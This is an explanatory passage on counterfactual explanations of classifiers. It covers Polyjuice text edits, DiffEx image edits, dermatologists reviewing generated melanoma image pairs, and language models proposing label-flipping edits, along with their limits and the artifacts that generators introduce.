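A program that returns only edits that flip the classifier's label will never show an expert the edits that should have flipped it and didn't. The generator that Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built in *Polyjuice* works without a classifier, so it isn't limited to such edits. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on pairs of similar sentences so that it would produce variations on any sentence. For "It is great for kids", these include "It is not great for kids", "It is scary for kids" and "It is great for no one". A user can request a type of change, such as a negation, or mark where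 the change should go.

Because Polyjuice doesn't aim for any label, people have to label its output. Crowd workers did this for three tasks: judging sentiment, comparing the meaning of two sentences, and spotting duplicate questions. Between 40% and 63% of the edits, depending on the task, had the same correct label as the original. Wu and colleagues discarded those and used the rest as contrast sets:

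| Contrast sets | Fall in accuracy from the originals | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice, sentiment | 8.9 points | 76.1% |
| Polyjuice, sentence pairs | 19.3 points | 56.4% |
| Polyjuice, duplicate questions | 12.2 points | 61.1% |
| Written by experts, average | 9.8 points | about 64% |

The generated sets were therefore roughly as hard for classifiers as the hand-written ones, and they took people around 70% less work. The two kinds of set could still expose different faults, because accuracy can fall by a similar amount even when classifiers fail on different kinds of edit.

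Polyjuice's edits also made good training data, and for sentence pairs they were at least as useful as those Kaushik and colleagues' workers had written from scratch. But in a pilot on two of the tasks, randomly chosen edits were sometimes no better than the same amount of ordinary data. Wu and colleagues suspect that Polyjuice couldn't identify the critical changes. They got better results by choosing where to edit themselves, for instance by blanking out "beneath" in "His surfboard is beneath him". A lawyer could do the same by marking "shall" and having software suggest twenty replacements.

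But Polyjuice may not work well on leases without further training. *TIGTEC* (2023), which presents another generator, points out that Polyjuice has to learn from existing pairs of originals and counterfactuals, which many classification tasks lack.

Wu and colleagues also used these edits to supplement attribution scores such as Shapley values. In their illustration, "great" and "kids" are important according to the scores, yet the classifier still labels the sentence positive when "scary" replaces "great" or "no one" replaces "kids". A reader would probably expect either change to flip the label, though the scores aren't necessarily wrong. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, people in Wu and colleagues' experiment couldn't predict how the model would behave on the edited sentences.

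### Editing images

Generative models can change a whole property of an image, such as the colour of a bird's beak, instead of scattered pixels. DiffEx, which Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025) describe in *Explaining in Diffusion*, starts with a list of properties to try. A model that handles both images and text looks at a few examples and writes the list, from general to specific: beak, beak colour, yellow. A second model edits a set of photographs to add or change each property, and DiffEx runs the classifier on the results. It measures a property's influence as the size of the change in the average score:

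I(s) = | average score after edit s − average score before |

It then tests more specific versions of the most influential properties, along with combinations. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone barely affected an age classifier's estimate, but changing both made the estimate much lower.

A classifier for pets was more likely to label an animal a dog if it wore a collar. Kazimi and colleagues suggest that more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs. Recognizing the collar as a spurious feature takes no expertise. But DiffEx also listed features for retinal scans, including "macular hole" and "hard exudates", and only an eye specialist could say whether the classifier was using those correctly.

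People seem to learn more from edited images than from heatmaps. When they had to identify which property of a bird mattered, they were right 88% of the time with DiffEx and 53% with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method. The weakness of DiffEx is that it tests only the properties that the first model listed.

### Dermatologists and generated pairs

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) avoided a fixed list of changes by having experts name them afterwards. It examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps that anyone could download.

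For each classifier, the researchers trained generative models to make two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. They discarded pairs that didn't fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and dermatologists rejected images with visible defects. This left 92 ordinary photographs and 100 taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Each photograph had one pair for each of the five classifiers, making 960 pairs.

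Two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, in random order, without knowing which image was which. They first said which one looked more like melanoma, then described every difference they noticed. For the first 100 pairs, they used their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add to it.

The most common difference was the darkness of the mark itself, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Nearly all the classifiers treated darker marks as more likely to be malignant, as doctors do. The exception was ModelDerm, which did the opposite on dermatoscope images, a type not included in its training data.

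Many differences lay outside the mark. Hair on the surrounding skin usually pushed the classifiers towards benign on dermatoscope images, and prominent skin grooves did the same for one app. Pinker skin pushed some classifiers towards benign and others towards malignant. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature establishing that doctors commonly use these signs. They don't dismiss all of them as spurious, because skin grooves can indicate a patient's age or the part of the body, and brown spots can indicate past exposure to the sun.

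Heatmaps of the same images told the researchers little beyond the fact that a classifier might be looking at the mark.

The results cover only images that the generators could edit cleanly for every classifier. The 92 ordinary photographs came from a collection of 889, and the classifiers might rely on other features in the rest.

### Language models as editors

A language model can edit text without MiCE's special training. A data scientist can ask it for the smallest change that would turn an obligation into a permission. The same model may also be the classifier, in which case it proposes edits to flip its own label.

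Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, tested whether such edits help a model name the words behind its decision. They wanted a method that needs fewer calls to a language model than LIME and Shapley values, which they say can take 100 to 1,000 calls per decision. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o labelled 100 reviews from each of three collections. In the simplest method, the model gave a label and listed its most important words. In another, it first edited the review to flip the label, and the researchers ran the edited review through the model to check whether the label had flipped. If it had, the model compared the two versions before listing the most important words. Otherwise, it used the simplest method.

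Tan and colleagues scored the chosen words by blanking them out, asking the model to refill the gaps so that the sentiment reversed, and running the edited text. Comparing two versions raised the share of flips by 0 to 8 percentage points. The largest gain, from 82% to 90%, was for Llama 3 with two words per film-review sentence.

The benefit is small, the samples are small, and the test is easy to pass. A model that can use any phrase may be able to reverse a short review by filling a gap almost anywhere in it, even if the original word had little influence. The comparison did not include a control with randomly chosen words blanked out, which would have shown how often this happens.

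Mayne and colleagues' results give a stronger reason not to trust unchecked edits. The seven models they tested usually failed to flip their own income predictions when they had to keep the change small. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest successful change only 15% of the time when asked for it, and 3% of the time when asked only for a change that worked. Reasoning models had no clear advantage.

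Unstable predictions do not explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B repeat the income task with 50 different wordings of the prompt, and 91% of the edits that originally failed also failed with all 50. Rewording the request for an edit didn't prevent the failures either. Current models may do better than these, which date from 2025 or earlier, but a data scientist can find out only by running the edits.

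The check should take place in a new conversation. If the original answer is still in the model's context, it may influence how the model labels the edited text.

With this check, even an unreliable editor is useful. If each proposal had an independent 36% chance of flipping the label, the average success rate for small changes on the income task, five proposals would give an 89% chance of at least one flip. Real proposals for the same clause would probably resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower. A failed proposal uses only one more run of the classifier, not the minutes an expert would spend on a failed edit.

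### Faults that come from the generator

Software produces flips much faster than people do for text. MiCE took about 15 seconds per film review, while Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers took about five minutes. It is less certain that software saves time for images. DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists needed about 30 minutes for 20 pairs, or some 24 hours each for all 960, and each of the ten generative models took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. But a dermatologist could hardly have redrawn hundreds of photographs by hand.

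Software also searches more widely, but a generator can make changes unrelated to the classifier, and an expert can mistake them for evidence of what the classifier uses. DeGrave and colleagues demonstrated this by training a classifier on images without red dots, so that it was unlikely to rely on one, and then adding a red dot to every melanoma in the images used to train the generator. The original version of their technique changed the dot when it redrew an image, which would have suggested that the classifier was using it. This happened because the technique rewarded images for resembling others with the target label, and the melanoma images all had a dot. After the researchers removed that reward, the generator stopped changing the dot.

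A similar problem could arise with leases. A language model that rewrites an obligation as a permission may also make the clause shorter and more polite, because permissions in its training data tended to be both. The lawyer would see three changes and wouldn't know which one the classifier had responded to.

Some features are hard to separate even after an expert notices that they change together. In DeGrave and colleagues' pairs, the malignant version of an ordinary photograph often had darker skin around the mark. The classifiers may have been more likely to predict cancer in people with darker skin, or they may have been reacting to poor lighting, and the generated images do not show which. Either would be a problem, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

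The researchers were able to test pinkness more cleanly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed amount, without a generative model, and running the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved one classifier's output towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. No existing tool could make such precise changes to most of the other properties, such as irregular patterns of pigment.

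Other flips have no description, such as those caused by changing scattered pixels or slightly adjusting dozens of numbers. Penalties like Kuriabov and colleagues' make such flips less common, but they also steer the search away from patterns that a classifier may be using. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that dermatologists can report only differences they notice and can put into words.

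Text has an advantage here because a lawyer can usually separate the software's changes by undoing them one at a time, as with a person's edit.
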